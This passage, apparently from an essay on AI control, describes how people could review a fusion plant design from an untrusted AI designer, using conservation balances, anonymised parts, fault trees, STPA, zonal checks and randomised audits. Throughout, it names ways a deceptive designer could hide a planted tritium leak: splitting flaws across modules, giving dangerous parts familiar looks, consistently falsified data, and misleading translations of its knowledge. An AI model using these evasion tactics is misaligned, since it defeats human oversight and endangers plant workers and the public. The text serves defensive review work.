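A more recent example comes from radio chips, where engineers usually build the metal structures that guide radio waves from templates whose behaviour they know. In *Deep-learning enabled generalized inverse design of multi-port radio-frequency and sub-terahertz passives*, Karahan, Liu and colleagues used AI to design structures outside those templates. Each design is a grid of metal and blank tiles that resembles a QR code. "Humans cannot really understand them, but they can work better," said Kaushik Sengupta,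 who led the research at Princeton, in The Engineer's *AI confounds humans with improved chip designs*.

People now understand these designs somewhat better. In *Deep-Learning-Based Pixelated Microwave Filter Design and Characterization using Electro-Optical Electric-Field Measurements*, Zhou, Bannister and colleagues (2026) measured the electric field above another AI-designed grid, a filter of 13 by 13 tiles. At frequencies that the filter lets through, the field followed one continuous path from input to output, partly through tiles that touch only at their corners. Near the cutoff, the pattern resembled that of coupled transmission lines, a structure engineers know well.

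In *Can Language Models See the Circuit in Pixelated RFIC Passives?*, Zhou and Sengupta (2026) later tested whether a language model can explain such grids. They gave Claude Opus 5.5 the layouts of 22 metal structures as plain text, with no calculator or simulator. Eight came from an automated search, and the rest were random patterns, hand-drawn loops and one straight line. The model described the main connections correctly in all 22. It also grouped the tiles by function and wrote an *equivalent circuit* for each layout, a circuit of ordinary parts that should behave the same way. Its numbers were less reliable. It typically placed features about 16% too low in frequency, and it identified the intended frequency of only three of the eight designs from the automated search.

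The model could use its explanations to repair designs. In one failing design, it identified a metal plate connected only to ground and proposed changing two tiles to connect the plate to the signal path. It predicted that this would reduce signal loss from 0.80 to 0.42 decibels, and a full simulation gave 0.46. With up to five simulations and 12 changed tiles per design, it improved all seven failing designs and brought five within specification. Zhou and Sengupta did not compare this with a simple trial-and-error search under the same limits, so some of the success may not have required understanding.

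Larger machines can be just as unfamiliar. The LIGO observatory detects gravitational waves, which are tiny ripples in space-time, by splitting a laser beam between two 4-kilometre arms. For *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (2023), Krenn, Drori and Adhikari had a program search through arrangements of lasers, mirrors and beam splitters. In simulation, 50 of its designs were more sensitive than an optimised version of LIGO's planned successor.

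The researchers simplified three of these designs and then explained them. Most designs they examined send laser light into each arm from the side instead of splitting one beam between the arms. In a detector for exploding stars, light pushes on 10-gram mirrors, which amplifies the signal about a thousandfold and adds little noise. This turned out to extend a known effect called an optical spring. The researchers published the whole collection, hoping others would find more tricks in it.

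A design that people can explain may still be flawed. Krenn and colleagues realised only after simplifying the detectors that heat in the mirrors of some of them would cause unacceptable noise. They had to raise the minimum distance between mirrors from 10 centimetres to 5 metres and optimise again. The search had also exploited gaps in the tests. When the program checked fewer than 100 frequencies, it found designs whose sensitivity peaked narrowly at exactly those frequencies. This happened without any intent to deceive, but an untrusted designer could do the same on purpose.

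Much of an AI-designed fusion plant will probably consist of recognisable pumps, pipes and coils, because builders have to buy or make them. Reviewers can save the methods below for parts they can't confidently name themselves.

### Describing a part by what passes through it

Reviewers can describe an unfamiliar object without knowing what it is for. They draw an imaginary closed surface around it and account for everything that crosses. For energy, electric charge and any other *conserved quantity*, meaning one that physical processes cannot create or destroy,

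amount in − amount out = increase inside.

For tritium, they also have to count what the blanket breeds, what the plasma burns and what decays.

Suppose the reviewers' own simulation of the passive buffer has 1,000 megawatts of heat entering from the coolant, 985 leaving in the steam and 5 escaping through the insulation, which leaves 10 megawatts unaccounted for. If that heat stayed inside 1,000 tonnes of steel, the steel would warm by about 70°C an hour. So if the buffer's temperature is steady, either the simulation is wrong or heat is leaving by a route that nobody has listed.

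The surface has to be drawn around the physical part rather than its box on a diagram. Thompson's circuit diagram showed no connection between some of the important cells and the output. But a surface drawn around one of those cells on the chip would have cut through power wiring and run close to other signals, giving an analyst places to look for a connection.

Subtraction works poorly for small flows. In a plant that burns 150 grams of tritium a day, a 1% error is 1.5 grams, ten times the example leak. For anything dangerous in small amounts, reviewers should calculate the flow through the surface directly, as they did with the seepage formula.

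Once reviewers know what crosses the surface, they can describe it in standard words. In *Development of a Functional Basis for Design*, Stone and Wood express each function as a verb and a flow of material, energy or signal. For example, a blender "converts solid to liquid" rather than "liquefies" food. Their vocabulary defines 32 basic verbs. For energy, they borrow a scheme in which many kinds of power are the product of an "effort" and a "flow", such as voltage and current or torque and speed of rotation. They treat signals separately, even though every signal is physically a flow of material or energy, because the information is what matters. This helps in a safety review because a signal of a few milliwatts can open a large valve but would be too small to notice in an energy balance.

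In 2002, Wood, Stone and colleagues merged this vocabulary with one from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology in *A Functional Basis for Engineering Design*. Applied to the passive buffer, such a vocabulary might give the following (the findings are invented).

| What the reviewers' simulation shows | Standard description | Consistent with "passive buffer"? |
|---|---|---|
| Heat passes from the coolant to the steam | Transfer thermal energy | Yes |
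| The steam stays hot for an hour after the plasma stops | Store thermal energy | Yes |
| Tritium reaches the steam | Transfer gas | No |
| A pump inside the object needs electricity | Convert electrical energy to mechanical energy | No |

Stone and Wood meant their vocabulary for designers, who begin with the purpose of a product and divide it into smaller functions. A leak has no purpose, so such a description would normally omit it. Reviewers of an untrusted design instead have to find the flows first, intended or not, and then choose a verb for each.

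A standard vocabulary should also make different people's descriptions easier to compare. Kurfman's *Theoretical Underpinnings of Functional Modeling* reports that in preliminary experiments at three universities, descriptions of a toaster, a power screwdriver and a toy dart gun were very repeatable. This is encouraging, but people already know what such products are for, and they would probably agree less about an object nobody had seen before.

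### Removing the designer's names

Reviewers can also find out how much they have been relying on names by taking them away.

1. After the design freeze, someone outside the review team makes a copy of the files and replaces every component's name with a random code.
2. The same person removes the names from file titles, drawing notes and control software, and shuffles the order of the parts list, which might otherwise reveal the designer's modules.
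3. The reviewers get the shapes, materials, temperatures, pressures and connections. They write down what each coded item does and what would happen if it failed.
4. They then see the original names and investigate every mismatch.

A pipe called "drain" may be renamed "K-17". If it leads from a high-pressure vessel to the outside through a disc that bursts at a set pressure, a competent reviewer will describe it as pressure relief, and the last step will reveal that this doesn't match the name "drain".

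Reviewing a design without names takes time and discards useful information, since most names are accurate even in a dishonest design. A reviewer who has to work out that K-40 is an ordinary water pump has less time to check whether it is big enough. It therefore makes sense for only some reviewers to work without names, starting with the items that matter most for safety. Removing names also doesn't fully hide what the parts are, because an experienced engineer will recognise a turbine by its shape. An untrusted designer could exploit that too, by making a dangerous part look like a familiar one.

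In their experiment, Zhou and Sengupta told the model that an evolutionary search had placed the tiles in five grids that were really random. The model still predicted the behaviour of these grids fairly well, with an average error of 0.15, compared with 0.83 for a fixed guess. A false label may therefore not easily mislead a reader who works from the physics. But the test covered only five grids, and nobody repeated it without the label for comparison.

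### Comparing two independent descriptions

Two teams can each describe the plant without names and sort its components into blocks, without talking to each other or seeing the designer's modules. If they produce much the same blocks, the blocks probably reflect something real about the plant. The *adjusted Rand index* measures how far two groupings agree, after allowing for chance:

index = (T − E) / (M − E)

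Here T is the number of pairs of components that share a block in both groupings, and E is the value of T expected by chance. M is the number of pairs that share a block in each grouping, averaged over the two. With 25 components in blocks of five, 50 of the 300 pairs share a block in each grouping, so M is 50 and E is 50 × 50 / 300, or about 8.3.

| How the two groupings compare | Pairs together in both | Index | Pairs together in at least one |
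|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | 50 | 1 | 50 |
| Identical except that two components swap blocks | 42 | 0.81 | 58 |
| Half of the pairs in common | 25 | 0.4 | 75 |
| As similar as chance would make them | about 8 | 0 | about 92 |
| Orthogonal (no pair together in both) | 0 | −0.2 | 100 |

A low index shouldn't worry reviewers too much because, as the last column shows, teams that disagree together cover more pairs if each reviews the plant in its own blocks. Two teams may also understand a plant equally well but divide it differently, perhaps because one groups parts by location and the other by function. Reviewers should worry instead if the teams disagree about what a part does.

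No standard threshold exists for this use, so the reviewers should choose one before the teams start. If they choose 0.4, a lower score could trigger the following steps.

1. List the pairs that one team grouped and the other separated, and pick out the components that appear most often.
2. Compare the two teams' descriptions of those components. If the descriptions match, keep both groupings.
3. If they differ, each team predicts what will happen when one of these components fails or changes slightly. The reviewers then run the change in their own simulation, or test a real component.
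4. If one team predicts correctly several times, use its description.
5. If neither does, treat the component as unexplained. It doesn't pass review until someone can explain it or the designer replaces it with something simpler.

Predictions test understanding better than a plausible description does. When Zhou and Sengupta's model proposed changes to a grid, it correctly predicted whether the loss would rise or fall in 21 of 26 cases. It predicted the size of the loss very accurately at 40 gigahertz but was too optimistic at 80. A team could similarly predict heat reliably and tritium poorly, so its predictions need to cover every hazard that matters.

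The index counts all pairs equally, so swapping two harmless parts lowers it as much as separating the heat exchanger from the ventilation. A high score can also be misleading if the teams trained on the same textbooks and made the same mistake, or if both saw the designer's modules beforehand. The index also requires a shared list of components, so the teams must agree on what counts as one component before they can calculate it.

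### Asking the designer to translate

The designer may have a good explanation of the passive buffer, so another option is to ask for it. Getting an AI to report what it knows in terms that people understand is called *eliciting latent knowledge*. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group, described the problem in 2021 with the example of an AI that guards a diamond. The owners watch the diamond through a camera. If a thief takes the diamond and leaves a photograph of it in front of the lens, the AI may know that the diamond is gone while the owners see nothing wrong.

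The owners could train the AI to answer questions by rewarding the answers they believe are correct. An AI that translates its knowledge honestly would do well in this training, but so would one that predicts what a person looking at the camera's picture would say. The two give different answers only when the picture fools people, and in those cases the owners would reward the wrong answer. Nobody has a general method that guarantees honest translation. The problem gets harder if the AI thinks in concepts that have no human equivalent, because then even an honest AI couldn't put what it knows into a simple sentence.

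The reviewers might ask whether tritium gets through the passive buffer. An honest translator would report what the designer calculated. The other kind of AI would say that none does, because a reviewer would conclude that from the documents, and it might sound just as confident as the honest translator.

Plant reviewers are better off than the diamond's owners because they can check many answers against physics. Zhou and Sengupta simulated each equivalent circuit exactly as the model had written it and compared the result with a full simulation of the metal. This let them separate the error caused by wrong explanations from the error caused by bad arithmetic, and most of it came from the explanations. Reviewers could do the same by requiring the designer to explain every unfamiliar part with a simple model that a computer can run. If that model doesn't behave like their own simulation of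 the part, they reject the explanation. A match supports the explanation only under the conditions they tested, so they should choose those conditions after the designer has submitted the model.

### Requiring a design that people can follow

The reviewers could avoid much of this work by refusing designs they cannot understand. They might require each part to have one main function, so the designer would have to replace the passive buffer with a separate heat exchanger, thermal store and tritium trap. The plant would probably be bigger and lose more heat, but engineers would know how to check each part.

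Krenn and colleagues give some idea of how much performance a design might lose when it is simplified. To simplify a detector, they set each mirror in turn to let through as much or as little light as possible, and kept the change if the sensitivity hardly fell. They also removed unnecessary gaps, replaced some groups of mirrors with single ones, and optimised what was left. For a detector of merging neutron stars, they accepted half the original sensitivity for a simpler layout. The original had averaged about four times the sensitivity of the optimised human design, so the simpler version should still be about twice as sensitive as the human one. A power plant that lost half its output would be useless, but nobody knows whether a simpler plant would lose 50% or 1%.

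Reviewers can also test a design by simplifying it, removing a part in their own simulation to see what changes. If nothing changes, the part is either unnecessary or has a purpose that nobody has stated. The test has to include accidents, because removing a relief valve may change nothing in normal operation. Reviewers should also remove parts in groups. When Thompson held certain cells constant one at a time, his automatic test detected no effect, but when he held them all constant, the circuit performed noticeably worse.

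The case for insisting on simple designs is stronger for a power plant than for a radio chip. A manufacturer can test a finished chip on a bench and throw it away if it fails, so using a design that nobody understands carries little risk. Nobody can test a whole fusion plant before building it. A reasonable compromise would be to require familiar parts wherever tritium, the magnets' stored energy or a protective system is involved, and to allow novel designs elsewhere. The reviewers would have to decide for themselves where the rule applies, because an untrusted designer could call a dangerous part harmless to escape it. They also need to apply the rule to the construction drawings, because the designer could simplify any separate description it gives them.

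## Dividing the plant by physics, hazard, location and lifecycle phase

Even in a plant made entirely of familiar parts, reviewers have to decide which parts to examine together. A dependency matrix gives them one grouping. They can also group parts by what flows through them, what harm they could cause, where they are, and how they change between construction and demolition. An untrusted designer can easily split a flaw between two modules, but keeping it split under all the other groupings too is much harder.

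### By physics

Tritium, heat, magnetic energy and neutrons each take their own route through the plant. Each route has one team, which follows it from end to end and checks that whatever goes in either comes out or is still inside.

| Flow | Components on the route | What must balance | Pairs outside the modules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tritium | Vacuum vessel, first wall, divertor, breeding blanket, blanket coolant loop, tritium extraction, tritium storage, fuel injection, heat exchanger, ventilation | Bred or delivered = burned + decayed + released + added to stock | 32 |
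| Heat | Heating system, first wall, divertor, breeding blanket, blanket coolant loop, heat exchanger, thermal store, turbine, condenser, cooling water | Fusion heat + plasma heating = electricity + waste heat + heat added to the store | 35 |
| Magnetic energy | The five magnet components, vacuum vessel, electrical distribution | Energy stored in the coils = energy drawn off + heat left in the coils and vessel | 11 |
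| Neutrons | Heating system, first wall, divertor, breeding blanket, vacuum vessel, coils | Neutrons from the plasma + extra ones released in the blanket = absorbed + escaped | 9 |

The tritium route has ten components and therefore 45 pairs. Thirteen of these pairs lie within a single one of the designer's modules. The other 32 span two modules, so no module reviewer saw both components. The coolant loop, the heat exchanger and the ventilation are all on the route, so the tritium team can see the whole planted leak. The route has twice as many components as a module, but the team only needs to know where the tritium in each one goes.

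A balance for the whole plant is too coarse to reveal the leak, so the team draws a smaller boundary. For DEMO's coolant, Hattab and colleagues write that purification removes about 96% of the incoming tritium and that the "remaining 6%" leaks, seeps out or decays. These figures add up to 102%, but anyone can recalculate the balance from the flow rates, concentration and total amount of tritium in their paper.

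| Tritium in DEMO's coolant | Milligrams a day |
|---|---|
| In from the blanket | 429 |
| Out through purification | 406 |
| Lost to decay | 10 |
| Out through leaks into the building | 9 |
| Out through leaks into the steam system | 6 |

The outflows come to 431 milligrams, so the balance closes to within 1%, and the 96% was probably a slip for 95%. A leak of 150 milligrams a day would be more than a third of that total. The example plant uses helium coolant instead of water, though, and much more tritium might enter it. The leak would be 15% of an inflow of 1 gram a day but only 0.3% of 50 grams, so the smaller boundary helps much less in plants where more tritium enters the coolant.

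Measurements on a working plant are less precise than these calculations, which are made before the plant exists. *Assessment of Challenges for Tritium Accountancy and Control in Fusion Energy Systems* (Sindelar, Babineau and colleagues, 2023) lists errors of about 1% for measuring stored tritium by the heat of its decay, and a few percent for tritium in flowing gas. Nobody has an established way to measure how much tritium the plasma burns or the blanket breeds. According to *A Community Plan for Fusion Energy and Discovery Plasma Sciences* (2020), a pilot plant would process several kilograms of tritium a day, because it has to handle far more fuel than it burns. An error of 1% would be tens of grams. The same plan notes that ITER will count its tritium by collecting all of it in storage beds, which a plant that runs continuously can't do.

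A monitor on the outgoing air would do much better. Sindelar and colleagues report that such monitors detect releases in real time at the Savannah River Site, a US government site that handles tritium. But the turbine hall wouldn't have a tritium monitor because it is a conventional building.

Reviewers can calculate much of the tritium balance with free software. Dark, Sircar and colleagues (2026), in *Multiphysics tritium transport modelling of the ARC breeding blanket with FESTIM*, linked three open-source programs to follow neutrons, molten salt and tritium through the blanket of ARC, a planned compact fusion plant. They found that the amount of tritium in the salt would level off at about 243 milligrams after about half an hour. The figure depended mostly on a numerical technique that keeps the calculation stable, so two honest teams could get different answers for the same design. The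 researchers also assumed that the salt enters the blanket with no tritium in it, which requires perfect tritium extraction, and a team following the tritium would go on to check that assumption.

The designer can also make a false balance add up by entering the leak under another name. "Retained in the pipe walls" would sound reasonable, since Sindelar and colleagues mention significant losses of this kind at Savannah River. Reviewers therefore need to calculate each entry separately instead of accepting the remainder as the value of the last one. They can also check the balances against each other. Breeding tritium from lithium takes neutrons, so the tritium team's figure for breeding has to match the neutron team's figure for absorption in lithium.

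Small gaps in the energy accounting matter too. Suppose the magnets store 40 gigajoules, and quench protection removes all but 0.1 gigajoules in an emergency. That remaining quarter of a percent could boil nearly 5 tonnes of liquid helium, and someone has to work out where the gas would go.

### By hazard

Another team starts from an unwanted outcome and uses fault trees, the method that exposed the battery flaw at Indian Point. Bell Laboratories developed fault trees in the early 1960s to analyse a missile system. *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015) divides the method into four steps, which would go like this for the example plant.

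1. Name the unwanted outcome. Here, the turbine hall releases more tritium than the site's limit.
2. Find the combination that would cause it. Tritium has to get into the hall's air, and the ventilation has to blow that air outside untreated.
3. Break each cause down further. Tritium gets into the air if it has passed through the heat exchanger into the steam and some steam leaks, or if a coolant pipe in the hall leaks.
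4. List the *minimal cut sets*, the smallest combinations of events that are enough to produce the outcome.

This tree has two minimal cut sets. In one, the coolant contains tritium, the heat exchanger lets it through, steam leaks, and the ventilation doesn't remove the tritium. In the other, the coolant contains tritium, a coolant pipe leaks, and the ventilation doesn't remove the tritium. The coolant loop, heat exchanger, turbine and ventilation are the components behind these events, so they form the team's block.

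Nothing has to break in the first cut set. The coolant always contains some tritium, steam systems usually leak a little, and the heat exchanger and ventilation are working as designed. If the team listed only broken parts, it would leave the planted flaw out of its fault tree, so it also has to include normal operating conditions.

European engineers have searched DEMO for hazards in a related way. Pinna, Carloni and colleagues (2016), in *Reference accident sequences for a Demonstration Fusion Power Plant*, asked what would happen if the plant lost each of its functions, such as removing heat. This suited an early design because they didn't need to know the details of each component. They reduced a long list of possible accidents to 21 reference events across four blanket designs. (Shaw and Butler (2023), in *Initial accident scenario analysis*, used the same method on DEMO's tritium plant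 and developed ten scenarios.)

Pinna and colleagues judged the most severe of the 21 to be a loss of vacuum in the condenser, a part that any coal plant has. Air gets into the steam system and the turbine shuts down. Steam escapes into the turbine building, together with tritium that has seeped through the steam generators. Unless the ventilation is promptly closed off, the tritium escapes outside. Meanwhile, the first wall, the blanket and the divertor all lose cooling at once. If the plasma doesn't stop quickly, they may overheat and burst inside the vacuum vessel.

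In the example plant, this accident would start in the power conversion module and spread to the plasma chamber, the blanket and the buildings. A reviewer of the power conversion module might see only a fault that stops the turbine. Pinna and colleagues also call for an estimate of the maximum amount of tritium the steam system could contain, which would expose the planted leak. A thermal store doesn't remove the danger, because in DEMO's version a break near the pump that moves the molten salt would also leave all the cooling loops with nowhere to send their heat.

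#### Unsafe control actions

Fault trees trace combinations of failures well, but some accidents happen even when every part works. *STPA Primer* (Leveson, 2013) describes a method for finding these, *Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis* (STPA). The team draws the plant as a set of control loops, in each of which a human or automatic controller gives commands and receives feedback. It then asks how each command could be unsafe and what could cause that.

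*Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) lists four ways a command can be unsafe. The table applies them to the command to close the turbine hall's ventilation in the condenser accident.

| How the command is unsafe | In the turbine hall |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives it | The control room leaves the ventilation running because no instrument there measures tritium |
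| Someone gives it when it does harm | The ventilation closes while steam is still pouring in, and the pressure damages the building |
| It comes too early or too late | The ventilation closes after most of the steam has gone outside |
| It stops too soon or lasts too long | The ventilation reopens before anyone has removed the tritium |

The first two rows conflict, because closing the ventilation keeps the tritium in but also traps the steam. The ventilation reviewer could approve a fast-closing damper while the building reviewer approves walls designed on the assumption that the vent stays open. Pinna and colleagues list both dangers and ask whether the turbine building needs its own way of relieving pressure.

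Sulaman and colleagues compared STPA with *failure mode and effects analysis* (FMEA), in which analysts ask how each component could fail and what would follow. They applied both to a system that brakes a car automatically before a collision.

| Found by | Hazards |
|---|---|
| Both methods | 13 |
| FMEA only | 8 |
| STPA only | 9 |
| Total | 30 |

FMEA found 21 hazards and STPA found 22, but either method alone would have missed more than a quarter of the total, which is a good reason to use both. However, a different person carried out each analysis, and two people using the same method might have disagreed about as much. The study can't separate the effect of the method from the effect of adding a second analyst.

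Abdulkhaleq and Wagner used a larger but less experienced group, 21 students, who applied fault trees, FMEA and STPA to three systems, including a train door controller. The students identified more software safety requirements with STPA but took longer. Teikari, who reviewed the methods for nuclear control systems, reports cases where STPA found faults that the older methods had missed. STPA probably belongs in the review of anything with software or operators in it. It doesn't look like a replacement for fault trees, and it wouldn't help with tritium seeping through a pipe unless someone had included the pipe in a control loop.

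### By location and outside event

Aircraft engineers have a well-developed way of handling parts that share only a location. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) describes three analyses for checking whether failures are independent.

- *Zonal analysis* takes one area of the aircraft at a time and asks whether a fault in any item there could harm its neighbours.
- *Particular-risk analysis* takes one outside event, such as a fire, a bird strike or leaking fluid, and follows it through everything it could damage.
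- *Common-mode analysis* takes parts that are supposed to back each other up, and looks for anything that could disable them together.

*On the Use of Qualitative Methods for Common Cause Analysis* (Johansson, Tengroth and Hjelmstedt, 2014) explains how the Swedish aircraft maker Saab does this. Its engineers used to inspect the first finished aircraft, but the cramped spaces were hard to see into and changes were expensive. They now start with the 3D computer model. A group of specialists goes through each zone with a checklist, drawing on Saab's records of past incidents.

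They found batteries too close to a fuel tank, where an overheating battery might have caused an explosion. Pipes carrying liquid coolant ran through the fuel tanks, where a leak into the fuel could have stopped the engine. Hydraulic pipes that were supposed to back each other up passed through the same clamp, but a diagram of the hydraulic system would show two separate pipes and leave out the clamp.

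A flaw can also lie across the boundary between two zones. Johansson and colleagues noticed that wires in two zones might be separated only by a thin wall, so they once treated the whole aircraft as a single zone and looked only at the wiring. Reviewers of a power plant could likewise treat the whole plant as one zone and look only at its cables, or only at its drains.

In the example plant, the zones would be rooms. Suppose a pipe from the helium refrigerator passes through a room with tritium storage tanks. The magnet reviewer knows about the pipe, and the fuel reviewer knows about the tanks. If the pipe breaks, very cold helium expands into the room, and the cold and pressure could damage the barriers that hold the tritium in. In *Lessons learnt from ITER safety & licensing for DEMO*, Taylor and Cortes name this as a hazard for any fusion plant with a large helium system, especially if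 the room contains radioactive material.

An outside event can defeat two safeguards at once. ITER surrounds its radioactive material with two barriers, the second of which includes the walls of the building. If tritium leaks into a room, mixes with air and explodes, the leak has already passed the first barrier and the explosion may break the second. ITER addresses this partly by dividing the building into fire zones and limiting the tritium in each where possible. The team reviewing by location could therefore add up the tritium in each zone's rooms and compare the total with the zone's limit.

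For common-mode analysis, Saab's engineers start from the places in a fault tree where two things must fail together. They turn each into a testable statement, such as "no single failure should cause loss of landing steering and landing braking". They check whether the two sides share a power source, software, a connector, a location, a manufacturer or a type of material. The example plant's reviewers could test whether any single fault disables both quench protection and its backup.

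Saab's engineers sometimes accept what they find. They accepted two circuit breakers from the same manufacturer in backup systems because the supplier's analysis already included manufacturing defects, at rates low enough to meet the requirements. That reasoning would be too lenient with an untrusted designer, which may have chosen a breaker that fails exactly when both are needed.

Aviation's methods were not made to catch a deceptive designer. SAE International's *Guidelines for Conducting the Safety Assessment Process on Civil Aircraft* (2023), the industry's standard for such analyses, does not cover security threats. The zonal checks should still work fairly well, since a pipe above a power supply is dangerous regardless of who put it there. Estimates of how often parts fail together are less useful when a possibly deceptive designer chose the parts.

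### By lifecycle phase

Most safety documents describe a plant in normal operation, but the plant also spends years in other conditions, with different people inside and some of its protection switched off. One team can review everything that happens in each lifecycle phase, one phase at a time.

| Phase | What is different | What the team asks |
|---|---|---|
| Construction | Parts are exposed, and later work can damage them | Can anyone still inspect this part after the next step? |
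| Commissioning | The first tests use no tritium | Which dangers cannot show up in these tests? |
| Operation | Everything is hot, cold or under pressure for months | What slowly builds up or wears out? |
| Maintenance | People enter, and some systems are off | Which systems are off at the same time? |
| Decommissioning | Crews remove cooling and ventilation while radioactive parts remain | Where does each part go, and what must keep working until then? |

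Taylor and Cortes give good evidence that the lifecycle phases matter. Studies before ITER's had neglected three sources of airborne releases, all of which arise from opening the vessel or handling what comes out of it. Tritium escapes from used components in storage, from the equipment that recovers it from dust and old parts, and from the vessel itself when crews let air in.

A flaw can also exist in only one phase. When the example plant shuts down for maintenance, its metal parts still contain tritium. *Multiscale Assessment of Tritium Behavior in Preliminary Fusion Pilot Plant Design* (2026) finds that pipes in the blanket and behind the plasma-facing parts can retain a large amount of it. In the study's simulation, the components stay hot for another 170 hours so that tritium can escape into the helium coolant.

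Suppose the designer's maintenance plan includes the same step, so the blanket stays hot for the first week of every shutdown. The plan also schedules yearly service of the tritium extraction system for that week, because the blanket isn't breeding new tritium. The helium in the coolant loop collects tritium all week with nothing to remove it. On the eighth day, a crew opens a valve in the loop and breathes in the tritium.

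All the components in this example work as specified, and the plant is safe throughout normal operation. The heating and service procedures are both sensible, but they are scheduled for the wrong dates. A reviewer of tritium extraction would probably approve of servicing the extraction system when the plasma is off. To find the flaw, someone has to put both procedures and the crew's work on the same calendar.

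Maintenance can also interrupt cooling, and radioactive parts keep producing heat after the plasma stops. Taylor and Cortes expect the parts of DEMO inside the vessel to produce about 10 watts per kilogram one day after shutdown, compared with less than 1 in ITER. Removing this heat can be a supporting function in ITER, but it may have to be a safety function in DEMO. A maintenance plan copied from ITER might therefore include switching off cooling water that the new plant still needs.

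Decommissioning is easy to leave for later. In 2013, according to Taylor and Cortes, French repositories had no disposal route for waste that was both activated by neutrons and contaminated with tritium. ITER therefore planned an interim store where the tritium could decay for several half-lives, each about 12 years. The store would need ventilation for decades after the rest of the plant had shut down, so reviewers should check what supplies its power.

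The designer writes the maintenance instructions as well as the design. The FAA lets aircraft makers assume that crews will carry out reasonable maintenance tasks correctly, but also expects the makers to consider likely mistakes. Reviewers of an untrusted design should estimate for themselves how often to check for hidden faults. If the designer specified a check every ten years for a valve that can stick after one year, reviewers would find nothing wrong in the drawings.

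### Counting the combinations

The reviewers can measure how much several divisions cover by counting the pairs of components that share a block in at least one division. They would cover the most with *orthogonal decompositions*, in which no two components share a block in more than one division. For 25 components in blocks of five, an old mathematical construction gives six such divisions.

| Module | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
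|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plasma chamber | Vacuum vessel **A** | First wall **B** | Divertor **C** | Heating system **D** | Plasma control **E** |
| Magnets | Coils **B** | Coil power supplies **C** | Quench protection **D** | Helium refrigerator **E** | Cryostat **A** |
| Blanket and fuel | Breeding blanket **C** | Blanket coolant loop **D** | Tritium extraction **E** | Tritium storage **A** | Fuel injection **B** |
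| Power conversion | Heat exchanger **D** | Turbine **E** | Condenser **A** | Thermal store **B** | Grid connection **C** |
| Buildings | Ventilation **E** | Electrical distribution **A** | Cooling water **B** | Remote handling **C** | Control room **D** |

The table's rows are the designer's modules and form the first decomposition. The columns form the second, and the letters form the third. Each row starts one letter later than the row above. Starting each row two, three or four letters later instead gives the other three decompositions.

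To see why this works, take two components in different rows and columns. If the second is r rows below the first and c columns to its right (negative if it is to the left), and each row starts s letters later than the one above, they share a letter when

s × r + c is a multiple of 5.

Because 5 is prime, exactly one value of s from 1 to 4 satisfies this. So every pair shares a block exactly once, and the six decompositions cover all 6 × 50 = 300 pairs.

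Coverage is much worse for combinations of three. Each block of five contains ten triples, so the 30 blocks cover 300 of the 2,300 possible triples, or 13%. The three subsystems involved in the tritium leak aren't among them. The heat exchanger and the ventilation share the first column, the coolant loop and the heat exchanger share the letter D, and the coolant loop and the ventilation share a block only in the decomposition where each row starts three letters later. Reviewers could therefore go through the plant six times and examine every pair without any one team reviewing all three subsystems together. If they had first shuffled each row at random, the three would have had a one-in-five chance of falling in the same block. Covering every triple with blocks of five would take at least 46 decompositions.

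The blocks also make little sense to an engineer. Block B contains the first wall, the coils, fuel injection, the thermal store and cooling water, and it is hard to say what a review team would look for there or who should be on the team.

Divisions based on physics, hazards and location make sense, but they overlap. Heat and tritium both pass through the first wall, the divertor, the blanket, the coolant loop and the heat exchanger, so two teams examine the same ten pairs of components. Parts that exchange heat also tend to be close together and appear in the same accidents. The blocks also differ in size. Some components are on several of the four physics routes, but remote handling, the control room and the grid connection are on none, so the physics reviewers have to rely on the other divisions to cover them. Together, the four routes contain 74 distinct pairs that the modules miss, which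 brings the total covered to 124 of 300.

Some of the overlap is useful. If one team has a 60% chance of recognising a flaw, two teams have an 84% chance, provided their misses are independent. The large tritium block also contains 120 triples, including the planted leak. The number of pairs covered is therefore a poor target on its own. A review that covers 124 pairs along routes where harm can travel may well find more flaws than a review of all 300.

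### When every division uses the designer's data

Dividing the plant in several ways does little good if all the teams use the same false number. Suppose the designer's data sheet understates how easily tritium passes through the heat exchanger's metal. The team checking the tritium balance will find that it closes, the team building the fault tree will treat the leak as negligible, and the team reviewing the turbine hall will see no reason for a monitor. Their agreement will look like strong evidence, even though all three relied on the same data sheet.

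Aviation authorities have struggled with a similar problem. The Certification Management Team's *Interpretation harmonization addressing Common Modes Errors in Critical Systems in Large Aircraft*, written by experts from the Brazilian, European, US and Canadian authorities, deals with requirements or design mistakes that backup systems have in common. Such a mistake is already present when the authorities certify the aircraft, but it may appear only under conditions the developers didn't anticipate. Two systems that everyone thought were independent can then fail together.

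The FAA treats any set of failures as a single failure unless someone can show that they are independent. Reviewers could apply the same rule to their own work. If two teams rely on the same unverified data sheet, their results would count as one on any point that depends on it. Each team would have to list the figures it took from the designer. Reviewers could then compare the lists and start by checking the figures that support the most conclusions.

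Reviewers can replace some of the designer's figures with figures from other sources. Dark and colleagues took the rate at which tritium spreads through molten salt from a database of hydrogen properties, and their nuclear data from a standard library. The hazard team can start from DEMO's 21 events instead of the designer's list of accidents. The team reviewing by lifecycle phase can ask pump and valve manufacturers how often their products need servicing.

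Teams can also share an assumption by relying on the same published figure. If the tritium team and the hazard team both copied the 1,000-fold reduction that Hattab and colleagues assume for a coating, neither would have checked it. Testing a sample of the real coating at the temperatures the plant will reach would be more useful than adding another review team.

Some data will always come from the designer, above all the shape and position of every part. The designer would find it difficult to lie about those because the builders use the same files. It could more easily lie about operating temperatures, control software and maintenance, which don't have to be final when construction starts. Using several divisions makes these lies harder to maintain. For example, if the designer understates the coolant's temperature to reduce the apparent leak, the heat team will find that the turbine produces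 too little power. Human forgers might well forget to change the second figure, but a capable AI probably wouldn't, so consistency between the divisions is weaker evidence of honesty than it would be for a plant designed by people.

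## Randomised audits across module boundaries

A capable designer can predict the divisions by physics, hazard, location and lifecycle phase, because anyone who knows the plant could draw them up. In a *cross-cutting audit*, reviewers wait until the designer has finished, then pick components at random, regardless of module boundaries, so the designer can't predict which ones they will pick. They check these components far more deeply than they could check the whole plant.

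### The order of the steps

1. Freeze the design. Copy all the files to storage the designer can't reach, and publish a hash of them (a short code, calculated from the files, that changes if anyone alters a single character).
2. Publish the numbered list of components and the exact rule for turning a random number into groups. Use the list that the reviewers rebuilt from the construction files, since a component missing from the list can never come up.
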